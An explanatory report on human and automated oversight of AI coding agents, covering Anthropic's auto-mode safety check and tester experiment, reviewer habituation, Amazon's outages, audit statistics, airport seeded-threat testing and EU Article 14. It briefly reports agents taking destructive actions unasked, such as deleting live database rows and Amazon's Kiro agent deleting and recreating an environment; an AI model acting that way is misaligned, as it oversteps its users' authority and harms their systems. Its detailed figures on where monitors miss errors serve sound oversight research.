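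*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that automated permission systems also missed some overreach in an outside benchmark when requests were deliberately ambiguous. In March, Anthropic recommended auto mode to people who would otherwise switch the prompts off, but called the change to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

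### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

By August, Anthropic had measured how carefully people approve permission prompts. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which served as a seeded error. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran.

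The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, while testers blocked six that the check allowed. The other numbers follow from these:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
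| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, stopping 943 commands instead of the 937 the check stopped alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the check missed. They caught six, so they tended to miss the same commands as the check.

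A second review that catches so little can still be worthwhile if the possible loss is large. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and reading a prompt takes three seconds of a programmer's time, worth five cents. With no automatic check, a tester's review pays for itself if the average dangerous command would cost more than about $370. After the automatic check, the average loss would have to exceed about $8,800. Losses range from far less than that for a scratch file to possibly far more for a company's customer database.

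People also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session, about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on, while the automatic check's rate stayed the same. This looks like the drop in attention that researchers observed when baggage screeners and radiologists had little to find. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. Unless the command appeared at a random point, the testers who got through 50 prompts before seeing it may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

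### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells the product, paid for the study and reported the results, and it benefits if agents can work longer. It says that people using auto mode at its team and enterprise customers complete about 25% more code changes. It does not say how many different dangerous commands the study used. If there were only a dozen, the check's 89% result could depend on how it handled one or two of them.

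The testers were also not working on their own projects. They could not lose work they cared about by approving a bad command, and they were less likely than a database's owner to know what mattered. But they knew someone was evaluating them and had not spent months clicking on the same prompts, both of which should have made them more careful.

A careful developer could therefore do much better than 13.6%. But to match the check, people would need a detection rate more than six times the testers', and radiologists caught only 70% of the cancers added to their normal mammogram reading. Even on Anthropic's 52 real cases, which are harder for the check and include some actions that employees had refused, the check detected 83%, still more than the radiologists. The exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but a typical user clicking through prompts is unlikely to do better than the check.

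Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. An AI model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

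These percentages do not show how often harm occurs across all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1,000 of every million manual sessions and 3,000 of every million auto mode sessions. That would mean 63 seriously harmful sessions per million with manual approval and 72 with auto mode, so auto mode would be slightly worse. Anthropic did not publish what share of sessions was flagged in each mode. Users also still had to turn on auto mode themselves in those months, and those who did may have given their agents different work.

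### A new default

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. Enterprise customers, and those using Claude through its programming interface or a cloud provider, still had to opt in, so that their administrators had time to review the change. In late September, Anthropic made auto mode the default in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan, according to its release notes (Anthropic, 2026). Sessions still start in Manual mode for organizations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. On October 22, Anthropic said that most other Claude apps would follow the next week on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and that enterprise administrators would get an email before their organization's default changed.

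People who had already chosen a mode kept it, although some were asked once whether they wanted to switch. The new default therefore mainly moved users who had never changed the setting, most of whom were still getting prompts. Users who had set Claude Code to skip all checks could go on skipping them. Auto mode would have been a clear gain for them, since any check is better than none, but they have to agree to switch.

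Unlike many organizations that change a default, Anthropic had compared results with and without the human check, and it told users about the change. However, it did not set a limit in advance on how much worse the results could be, as the researchers in the Swedish mammography trial had. Anthropic also did not state in its August announcement what result would make it bring the prompts back for everyone.

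Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Vorwerck describes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, who switches out of auto mode and verifies each action by hand when a session touches such systems. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose to feature these customers, so their habits may not be typical.

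Users who follow the advice appear to lose the automatic check on the commands they review. In Manual mode, the user's approval replaces it. In auto mode, users can write a rule that makes certain commands prompt them, but by the documented order of checks, a command that matches the rule goes to the user and not to the second model. Using both checks would be better for dangerous changes. If a careful person caught 70% of the commands that the automatic check allowed in the experiment, the two together would stop about 97%.

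### Bringing the prompts back

A user can restore the prompts by changing one setting, or with a keystroke during a session. Administrators can make Manual mode the default for a whole organization or disable auto mode. In September, Anthropic made some unattended runs start in auto mode, but it reversed that change in a later version. Those runs start in Manual mode again unless someone has set them otherwise, and the program blocks any action that would need approval.

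But turning on Manual mode may not restore much review. When a user leaves auto mode, Claude Code reinstates the broad standing permissions that auto mode had set aside. A user who once allowed any Python code will get no prompt before the agent runs it, and the automatic check will no longer cover it either. To restore review, that user would also have to delete the old permissions.

Bringing back the prompts may also disrupt how programmers now work. By Vorwerck's account, Claude now runs nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with its automatic reviewer than in manual mode. A programmer who relies on several agents at once, or on one that works overnight, would return to find them stopped at the first prompt. Reviewing every action would mean giving up much of that work, and people in a hurry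 to avoid that would probably approve actions without checking them.

Auto mode also has a switching rule: if the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This resembles a factory returning to full inspection after a defect, except that the more intensive check here, human approval, performed worse in the experiment, and worst in long sessions. The user might do better than the 5% that testers managed after 50 prompts, because someone in auto mode may have seen hardly any prompts, and one that follows several blocks is itself a warning.

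However, Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the check lacks information about the user's systems. If the check wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, as it did in March, false alarms alone would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 5,000 harmless actions. If users find that most of these prompts are false alarms, they may learn to dismiss them, as doctors do with drug warnings. Approving the action also returns the session to auto mode, so human review can end after one approval.

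These settings don't undo what the agent has already done. Programmers can usually reverse edits to a project's files, but they can't take back a password sent to an outside server. Claude Code saves a transcript of each session on the user's computer, so a team could review the commands that someone approved without reading. Few seem to, since only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited what their agents did.

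## Code written by AI agents: how reviewers and companies change their checking

People can approve an agent's commands one by one. When the agent finishes a change, someone usually also decides whether to add the new code to the project. Programmers do this through a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into the project's main code that shows which lines would be added or removed. In code review, a colleague reads those lines, comments on particular ones where needed, and then approves the change, asks for corrections or just leaves remarks. Many projects also run automatic tests on the proposed code.

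A code reviewer sees a finished piece of work, which is easier to judge than a single command. But agents can write pull requests much faster than people can read them.

### More approvals and fewer comments

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined reviews of pull requests that AI agents submitted to public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub between January and July 2025. They selected 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these requests, for a total of 11,429 reviews. They compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones, and also sorted all the reviews into ten equal groups by how many the reviewer had already done.

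| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change (each reviewer's early and late halves) | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Reviews that approved the change (least and most experienced tenths) | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review (same tenths) | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review (same tenths) | 18.6 | 13.5 |
| Median time from the request to the review (halves) | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

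Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% did not change. The longer delay includes the time a request spent waiting for someone to open it, so it doesn't show that people read more carefully. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation under a growing workload, in which reviewers who have had many good experiences inspect the code less and approve by reflex.

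The comparison of halves is a safer measure of the rise than the comparison of tenths, because every reviewer appears in both halves. Yu and colleagues seem to have formed the tenths by each review's position in its reviewer's sequence, so that anyone's first review counts as less experienced than anyone's twentieth. Half of the reviewers wrote 17 reviews or fewer, and reviews beyond the 17th make up at least 40% of the total. The last four tenths would then come entirely from reviewers who wrote more than 17. If these busier reviewers had always approved more, the rate would climb across the tenths even if nobody had changed.

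The approval rate is also the share of reviews that are approvals, and one pull request can receive several reviews. A rise from 30.1% to 36.8% means one approval for every 2.7 reviews instead of every 3.3. The rate could have risen because reviewers approved the same pull requests after fewer rounds of comments.

### Habituation or better code

If reviewers had become more lenient with everyone, they would also have approved human-written changes more often. To check this, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of pull requests that people had written in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved human-written changes in 37.8% of reviews and agents' changes in 30.7%. By June, the rate had fallen to 29.1% for human-written changes and risen to about 40% for agents' changes.

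This comparison does not separate habituation from better agents, since either would raise the approval rate for agents' code but not for people's. The projects may also have started giving agents the easy changes and leaving the hard ones to people, which would raise the approval rate for agents and lower it for people. The typical size of agents' pull requests stayed about the same, but that does not rule out such a shift, because a one-line change can be harder to get right than a long one.

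The researchers' main evidence for habituation is that reviewers commented less, and those whose approval rates rose the most also tended to cut their comments the most. They argue that reviewers who had simply learned to trust good code would approve more often but inspect it as closely as before.

However, a rising approval rate would lower the average number of comments per review if approvals usually contain fewer comments than other reviews. Suppose approvals contain none, and all other reviews average 1.4 comments throughout. At the approval rates in the first and last tenths, the average would drop from 1.01 comments to 0.81, close to the 0.79 that Yu and colleagues found, even though reviewers commented on flawed code as much as ever. Some approvals surely include comments, so the rising approval rate probably doesn't explain the whole fall. A fairer test would compare comments on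 early and late approvals, though even those could fall because better code gives a careful reader less to comment on.

Two other checks are also inconclusive. In separate calculations for each reviewer, experience predicted approval and the calendar date did not. But a reviewer's experience always increases with the date, and a median of 17 reviews per person is little data for separating their effects. Among people who reviewed code from several agents, approval rates rose by similar amounts for Codex, Copilot and Devin (9.4, 9.8 and 8.7 percentage points). This counts against the idea that approval rose because one company's product improved, but all three agents received updates in 2025, so all three may have improved.

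Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure code quality and so can't rule out that reviewers were right to approve more. Their study is good evidence that approvals rose, but it does little to show why. Agents have also improved a great deal since July 2025, so even a careful reviewer would probably approve more of their code today.

### What programmers miss when they do check

Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by planting the faults themselves. In 12 interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, AI users said they checked less when the stakes were low, time was short or the tool had a good record. The researchers then planted faults to find out whether people who check selectively still notice when a closer look is needed.

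In one study, 36 people, mostly intermediate Python programmers, completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, made a mistake that an automatic test caught in two, and made a mistake that the test missed in the other two. Participants were warned in the instructions that the test covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent faults for which the researchers had results. The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so a different choice of faults could have produced a very different average.

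Most participants who missed a fault had tried to check. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the required test, but many just reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the mistake, because the balance should have been zero. Participants produced evidence that could reveal the fault in only 35 cases, and in five of those they did not understand it.

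Participants were also confident in faulty work, rating their confidence at four or five out of five for 34 of the 43 faults they missed. A team therefore can't rely on reviewers to report when they are unsure. Time was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent fault and 5.8 minutes where they did not, although part of that gap must be the time spent on the repair.

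One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth more effort, so someone reviewing code that runs a business might do better. But these participants were in a laboratory, wore eye-tracking glasses and had only six tasks, which may have made them more careful than reviewers at work.

After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had worked. Participants then fixed 51% of silent faults, up from 28%. They tested the right thing and understood the result more often, though they did not check more often. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but one participant said that after failing a task they suspected "a trap" and checked more thoroughly from then on.

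A visible failure may have had a much briefer effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a task with a failed test, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the true difference could easily be much smaller. If the difference is real, an organization that becomes more careful after an accident may not stay careful for long.

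### Amazon after its outages

Amazon had such an accident in March 2026. Its retail site had four serious failures in one week, including a six-hour one that stopped customers from checking out, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. The Financial Times and Amazon disagree about AI's role in the failures and what the company did next.

*Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, in the Financial Times, described a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the retail site's systems, and reported that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presented this as a new requirement in addition to Amazon's ordinary code review. The briefing linked a "trend of incidents"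 to AI-assisted changes, among other causes. Roytburg recounts that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting, and that someone had removed the reference to generative AI beforehand.

Amazon responded that only one of the incidents involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool took from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. The company said none of the incidents involved AI-written code and called reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI "false." It also said junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

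The two accounts of the causes conflict less than they seem to. The deleted passage described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's account covered the outages of a single week. An engineer can also write an "AI-assisted" change by hand on an AI tool's advice, and Amazon could truthfully say that such a change contained no AI-written code. But outsiders can't determine how much AI contributed. Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, which carries a report from The Register, points out that Amazon provided no data for an independent analysis.

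The accounts of the sign-off rule contradict each other. Treadwell may have described a plan that the company then dropped, or the newspaper may have misread the note. Amazon's denial is specific, so it would be unwise to cite Amazon as a company that made senior engineers approve all AI-assisted work.

There is better evidence that Amazon tightened review in another way. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 systems that directly affect retail customers. Engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before releasing it. This agrees with internal documents CNBC obtained, in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. As NDTV describes it, the rule applied to any change to the covered systems, whether or not AI had helped write it. Amazon could therefore have tightened review and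 still been right to deny having a special rule for AI.

Basing the rule on the system also makes it easier to enforce. A rule for AI-assisted changes relies on engineers to say when they used AI, and those who want to avoid a delay have a reason not to disclose it.

### What Amazon's case shows about restoring review

Amazon evidently had the authority to demand more review quickly, but it is less clear whether it had enough reviewers. Its cloud division, AWS, had faced a similar problem after a 13-hour interruption in December 2025. GeekWire reported that, according to the Financial Times's sources, engineers had let the company's Kiro coding agent make changes and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment." The proposed remedy was mandatory peer review of AI-generated changes to live systems, but the blog Last Week in AWS objected that this needed the people Amazon was laying off.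 The company cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January. But Roytburg describes the October cuts as mostly middle managers, so the totals don't show how many code reviewers Amazon lost.

A second review helps only if it catches faults the first one missed. Suppose each reviewer detects 39% of faults, the share that Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed. Two independent reviewers would together catch about 63%. If the second mostly trusted the first, they would catch closer to 39%, while doing twice the work of a single reviewer.

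The same experiment offers some support for asking senior engineers to do the second review. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent faults, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, although the experiment included only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A senior engineer might also have known that the wiki in Amazon's AI-related incident was out of date. But senior engineers are scarce, and giving them a long queue of mostly correct changes would create the conditions in which people stop checking carefully.

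Nobody outside Amazon can tell whether the reset prevented any outages. Four serious failures in a week is unusual, so the following weeks would probably have been better whatever the company did. Amazon could have learned more by first applying the reset to half of the 335 systems, chosen at random, and comparing them with the rest.

The reset also had a fixed length of 90 days, so it would end whether or not the code had improved. A factory's switching rule, by contrast, keeps inspectors at the tightened level until enough lots pass. A reset that began in March would have ended in June. That month, Amazon's top security engineer argued that human approval breaks down under repetition (Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). This one remark suggests that at least some of Amazon's leaders doubted that more approvals were a lasting solution, though it does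 not establish the company's policy.

By autumn, Amazon was again emphasizing results. In October it revised its job guideline for software engineers, and Terkowitz (2026) explained in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* that the outcome matters most, whatever tools an engineer uses. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that an AWS team had taken a new AI model from concept to public release in less than a week. The guideline and the release show that the company still valued speed, which works against any rule requiring extra review, but they don't show what became of the two-review rule.

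### Surveys of companies that use agents

Other companies also seemed to become more cautious in 2026. In surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat, the share of organizations that let agents change live systems without human review, or were working to allow it within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42% (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). Both comparisons exclude organizations that don't use autonomous agents.

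VentureBeat's two surveys questioned separate groups of readers and panel members who chose to take part, rather than following the same firms. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organizations that used autonomous agents. The July survey covered 108 enterprises, according to Renascence. A drop of 19 percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance between random samples of that size, but these samples were not random. More of the August respondents had the final say on buying AI. This alone doesn't explain the drop, since the share also fell among people with that authority, from 88% to 61%.

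The July figure may have been unusually high. *The agent evaluation gap* (Machine Learning Times, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the 157 enterprises in VentureBeat's June survey allowed such changes or were working toward them. If the June figure is comparable, about half of the fall from July to August reversed a rise from June to July.

The 56% also combines two groups of organizations with autonomous agents. In August, 32% already let some low-risk agents or changes through without review, and another 24% were building systems to do so. The total would fall equally if a company abandoned a plan to drop review or restored a review it had dropped, so the surveys don't show that any company brought review back.

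Companies have a reason to hesitate. In August, 61% of respondents whose organizations test agents before release said that an agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers within the past year, up from 49% in July. Like the programmers in the laboratory, these companies had seen that software can pass its tests and still not work. But Plumb warns that the data do not establish why respondents became more cautious.

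A separate survey, reported in *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026), suggests that most organizations still restricted what agents could do on their own. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other technology workers in 177 countries, and 82% of them worried about agents' accuracy and security.

Some managers, by contrast, want engineers to ship AI-written code without reading it. Majors (2026), in *AI enthusiasts are in a race against time*, describes a conference talk about large projects that the speaker had finished in weeks with AI. Afterwards, audience members complained that their own engineers resisted "shipping code without reading it." Majors knew many of the speaker's colleagues, who said that some teams were still cleaning up after those projects months later. This is one person's account of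 one company, but it illustrates how a manager can count the time saved by skipping review and overlook the repair work that falls to other teams.

Companies that keep human approval also need people to do it. Among VentureBeat's respondents, 31% in July and 30% in August expected human review to be their fastest-growing spending on reliability. The rest may also plan to spend more on review, since VentureBeat asked only which area would grow most. If agents produce more code and the number of reviewers stays the same, companies will have to accept longer queues or quicker approvals.

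## What the cases imply for policies on deploying AI agents

A company whose agents produce more work than its staff can read has to choose which actions people will check, and it needs a way to find the errors they miss. Researchers, regulators and AI companies have proposed policies for this, and most resemble ones that factories, hospitals or airports have already tried.

### Keeping people for costly or irreversible actions

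One common proposal is to ask a person only about actions that could do serious or lasting damage. Mitchell and colleagues describe two versions. In one, the organization lists in advance what an agent may do without approval. In the other, the agent stops before a consequential step and may offer several options, so that the user has to choose between them instead of just clicking yes. Singapore's guidance on AI agents also recommends human approval when an agent behaves unusually. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy is a design choice separate from its ability, so a developer can make even a very capable agent consult its user.

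Requiring approval only for irreversible actions can save reviewers a lot of time. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated, a team whose agents take 20,000 actions a week would have 160 to approve. Spending five minutes on each would take about 13 hours, whereas spending ten seconds on each of the 20,000 would take about 56 hours.

Selecting only the serious cases for review doesn't guarantee people will read them. Doctors at Leuven overrode 88% of the most severe drug warnings. This policy also depends on sorting actions correctly, which is hard when a short command can run any code. Amazon's reported two-review rule avoided much of this problem by covering every change to certain critical systems, whatever the change seemed to do.

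The timing of a review also matters. The FAA employee who signed off on the Alaska Airlines jet probably could not see that bolts were missing behind the finished cabin wall. Someone who approves an agent's final step may likewise be unable to see earlier mistakes, so reviewing the plan earlier could be more useful.

### Random audits, and how many checks they take

People can check a random sample of the remaining actions afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues recommend audits of past decisions, and organizations could add a switching rule based on the factory plans. The difficulty is the size of the sample.

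A team that checks n randomly chosen agent actions and finds no serious error can say with 95% confidence that the true rate of serious errors is below about 3/n. If a share p of the agent's actions contain a serious error, the chance that the sample contains none is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small and falls to 5% when pn is about 3. If the auditors catch only a share d of the serious errors in the actions they check, the limit rises to about 3/(d × n).

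The table applies this to a team with 20 hours a week for audits. At five minutes per check, the team can do 240 checks a week.

| Error rate to rule out | Share of errors auditors catch | Clean checks needed | Hours | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100% | 300 | 25 | about 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 3,000 | 250 | 12.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 3,750 | 313 | 16 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 10,000 | 833 | 42 |
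| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 30,000 | 2,500 | 125 |

If its auditors catch 30% of errors, the team needs most of a year to rule out a serious error rate above 1 in 1,000. By then the company will probably have replaced the model, and the old model's clean record is weak evidence about the new one. Even with perfect auditors, 3,000 checks can rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 only if they find no serious errors. If they find one, the lowest limit they can establish is about 1.6 in 1,000.

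Auditors usually make better use of their time by checking fewer actions more carefully. An auditor who catches 80% of errors needs to check fewer actions than one who catches 30%, and can spend 2.7 times as long on each and finish at the same time. Having two people check the same actions is less efficient. If each independently catches 30% of errors, together they catch 51%, so they need to review only about 5,900 actions. That takes 11,800 checks, compared with 10,000 for a single auditor. Auditors can't rule out a kind of error they never recognize, however many actions they check.

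Even a successful audit would not be very reassuring about the worst errors. With 20,000 actions a week, a serious error rate just under 1 in 1,000 still means almost 20 serious errors a week. Audits are better suited to errors that a company can repair and can tolerate occasionally. An action that could destroy a customer database needs to be checked beforehand.

A switching rule might require people to check every action of a given kind until 300 in a row are clean, and then one in 20 until a serious error turns up. But the team can't go back to checking every action while the agent runs at its normal speed, because checking 20,000 actions a week would take about 1,670 hours. It would have to slow the agent down or suspend its permission for that kind of action until someone has found the cause of the error. American military buyers can treat a supplier similarly when defects keep it under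 full inspection for too long.

### Seeded errors: the evidence from airports

Audits and approvals both depend on the detection rate, which airports have long measured with the fake guns, knives and bombs that their software projects into X-ray images of real bags. After spotting a fake, the screener examines the bag again without it. Many countries require such a system, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

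*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, examines whether the scores are meaningful. It analyzes 1,199,838 fake threats that 728 screeners saw at a European airport between July 2015 and June 2019. The fakes appeared in 2.9% of bags, and the screeners knew the airport was using the fakes to monitor their performance. The airport also ran covert tests, in which recruits tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their baggage.

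Screeners caught the item in 79% of the 1,184 covert tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the fakes had 46% higher odds of catching a real item, which corresponds to a detection rate of about 85% instead of 79%. An earlier study had found a moderate correlation in one dataset and none in another, so this is useful evidence that seeded errors measure how well people detect real ones.

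These scores make screeners look better at finding real threats than they are, though. Screeners caught a larger share of the fakes than of the items in covert tests, and Buser and colleagues warn against expecting someone who spots 90% of the fakes to spot 90% of real threats. Part of the reason is that some fakes look wrong, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), by the same team as the 2022 study, reports a test in which 83 screeners searched images from a large European airport. About one fake in six had this or another visible flaw. The paper estimates that without the badly aligned fakes, screeners would have missed 12.8% of the fakes instead of 11.7%. The difference is small, so most of the gap between fakes and covert tests probably has other causes, such as harder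 items in the tests or screeners' familiarity with the stored images.

Familiarity also makes it hard to tell whether seeding improves detection. Scores on the fakes rose over the four years, but screeners may have learned to recognize the pictures, since the airport was only sure of replacing at least 10% of them a year. There was also no comparison group of screeners who worked without fakes. Laboratory experiments give some reason for optimism, because people find more targets when targets are more common. But people also raise more false alarms then, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, and the airport data could not show whether that happened there.

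An organization can also adopt a program of seeded errors and then mostly fail to carry it out. In every year of data that GAO (2016) examined, US airports failed to send their results to the national database as the rules required, which limited the government's ability to use the results for training. The next year, covert tests by government inspectors found deficiencies in US screeners' performance, according to GAO's *Aviation Security*.

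Testing the people who review AI agents with seeded errors would take a fair amount of data. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 fakes per screener were enough for a rough ranking. They recommend a higher standard if low scores have consequences for individuals, and meeting it took between 159 and 324 fakes per half-year, depending on the period. If 2.9% of permission prompts were seeded, the rate used at the airport, a programmer would have to answer about 3,450 prompts to see 100 seeded ones. But a company that only wants its team's detection rate can pool the results. Ten programmers who each saw ten seeded prompts would give a figure accurate to within about ten percentage points.

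The software must also stop seeded commands from running and keep any planted bugs that reviewers miss out of the finished product. Mitchell and colleagues, who call seeded errors "canaries," suggest that missing one could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. They acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to raise their scores. Some airports already reward or penalize screeners for their results, which gives screeners a reason to learn what the fakes look like. Reporting only team results would reduce that temptation. Airports also keep running covert tests, partly because a screener who learns that a suspicious bag holds no fake may wrongly conclude that it is safe.

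### Comparing before withdrawing

An organization that wants to drop a human check can first run the work with and without it, as the FAA and Boeing did in alternating weeks and the Swedish researchers did in a randomized trial. A company could randomly choose which of an agent's tasks keep human approval, and decide beforehand how much worse a result it would accept. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest having reviewers record their own decision before they see the AI's recommendation, so that it doesn't sway them. This would also let the company compare the two decisions on the same case.

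Serious errors are usually too rare to measure well in a short comparison. To distinguish an error rate of 1 in 1,000 from 2 in 1,000 by the usual statistical standards, a company would need about 23,500 actions in each group, and someone would have to determine which of them had gone wrong. Seeded errors make the task much easier, because about 290 in each group would be enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 70% of them from one who catches 80%.

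Anthropic's experiment with hired testers had this advantage, but the company's data from real sessions could not show which arrangement led to less harm. To compare arrangements well, an organization would therefore need to plant errors to measure detection and also track real outcomes for as long as is practical.

### Exemptions that expire

The result of a comparison becomes less reliable as the software changes. A company could therefore have any permission to skip review expire on a fixed date, or whenever the model changes, unless someone renews it based on recent results. A similar rule bars US airline pilots from flying passengers unless they have made enough recent takeoffs and landings.

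When a check is paused, an expiry date on the pause helps if everyone forgets about the check. With such a date, Oregon's flu-vaccine reminder would have come back by default in the two seasons when nobody switched it on. Under Amazon's 90-day reset, by contrast, the extra review itself expired.

When permissions expire, people may renew them without looking. If a company had 200 programmers with ten standing permissions each, and every permission expired after 90 days, the programmers would face about 8,000 renewals a year and would soon click through them like any other prompt. The company could let unused permissions expire and ask for evidence only when renewing the powerful ones. It would also need enough reviewers to take over when a permission lapses, or managers will renew everything to keep the work moving.

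*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that a third party issue certificates showing other developers how autonomously an agent behaves. If these certificates expired, someone would at least have to look at the agent again.

### Time to review and time to practice

Audits, seeded errors and comparisons all use staff time that a company may have hoped to save. Mitchell and colleagues propose that organizations schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, split long-running oversight into shifts and have staff regularly do the underlying work without AI. They also propose choosing reviewers who gain nothing from approving the output and removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. The Cigna doctor described that kind of pressure when she said her bosses told her to speed up or risk her job.

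To protect airport screeners' attention, the EU lets them inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over that period. The limit is a cautious guess, and the best interval for someone reading code could be quite different.

The evidence for unaided practice comes mostly from the case of the Finnish accountants. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that practice alone may not keep people attentive, so a company should also test its staff's skill.

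Managers will be tempted to cut the time for audits and practice first, because nothing visibly goes wrong when they do. If agents save a team 100 hours a week, the company could commit 20 of them to this work before counting the rest as savings. The 240 weekly checks in the audit example would take all 20 hours and leave none for practice, so even a fifth of the time saved is a modest allowance.

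### A second AI model as reviewer

A second model can examine every action without getting tired, and in Anthropic's experiment it stopped far more dangerous commands than the testers did. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks, but to supplement human review and for properties that can be checked without judgment.

The most promising arrangement may be to have people review only the actions that the second model flags. Suppose agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. Based on the March figures for Anthropic's check, the second model would flag about 83 of the dangerous actions and about 400 harmless ones. About one in six of the flagged actions would be dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 of all actions. People are far better at spotting what they are looking for when it is that common. Reviewing each flagged action for five minutes would take about 40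 hours.

The other 17 dangerous actions would go through among about 99,500 unflagged ones. Even auditors who never made a mistake would have to examine nearly 5,900 randomly chosen unflagged actions, on average, to find one dangerous one. The human reviewer can't catch them either, because the reviewer sees only the actions that the check flags.

A company should therefore test the second model as it would test a human reviewer, using seeded errors that the model's vendor did not choose, and repeat the test after every update. It should also measure how often people wrongly release what the model has blocked.

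### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include AI used in sensitive areas such as education, asylum and criminal justice, and AI used as a safety component of certain regulated products. The European Commission has estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The category would cover an agent that decides asylum claims, but often not one that edits a company's own software.

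According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must fit the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
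- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely, with a button or something similar.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate.

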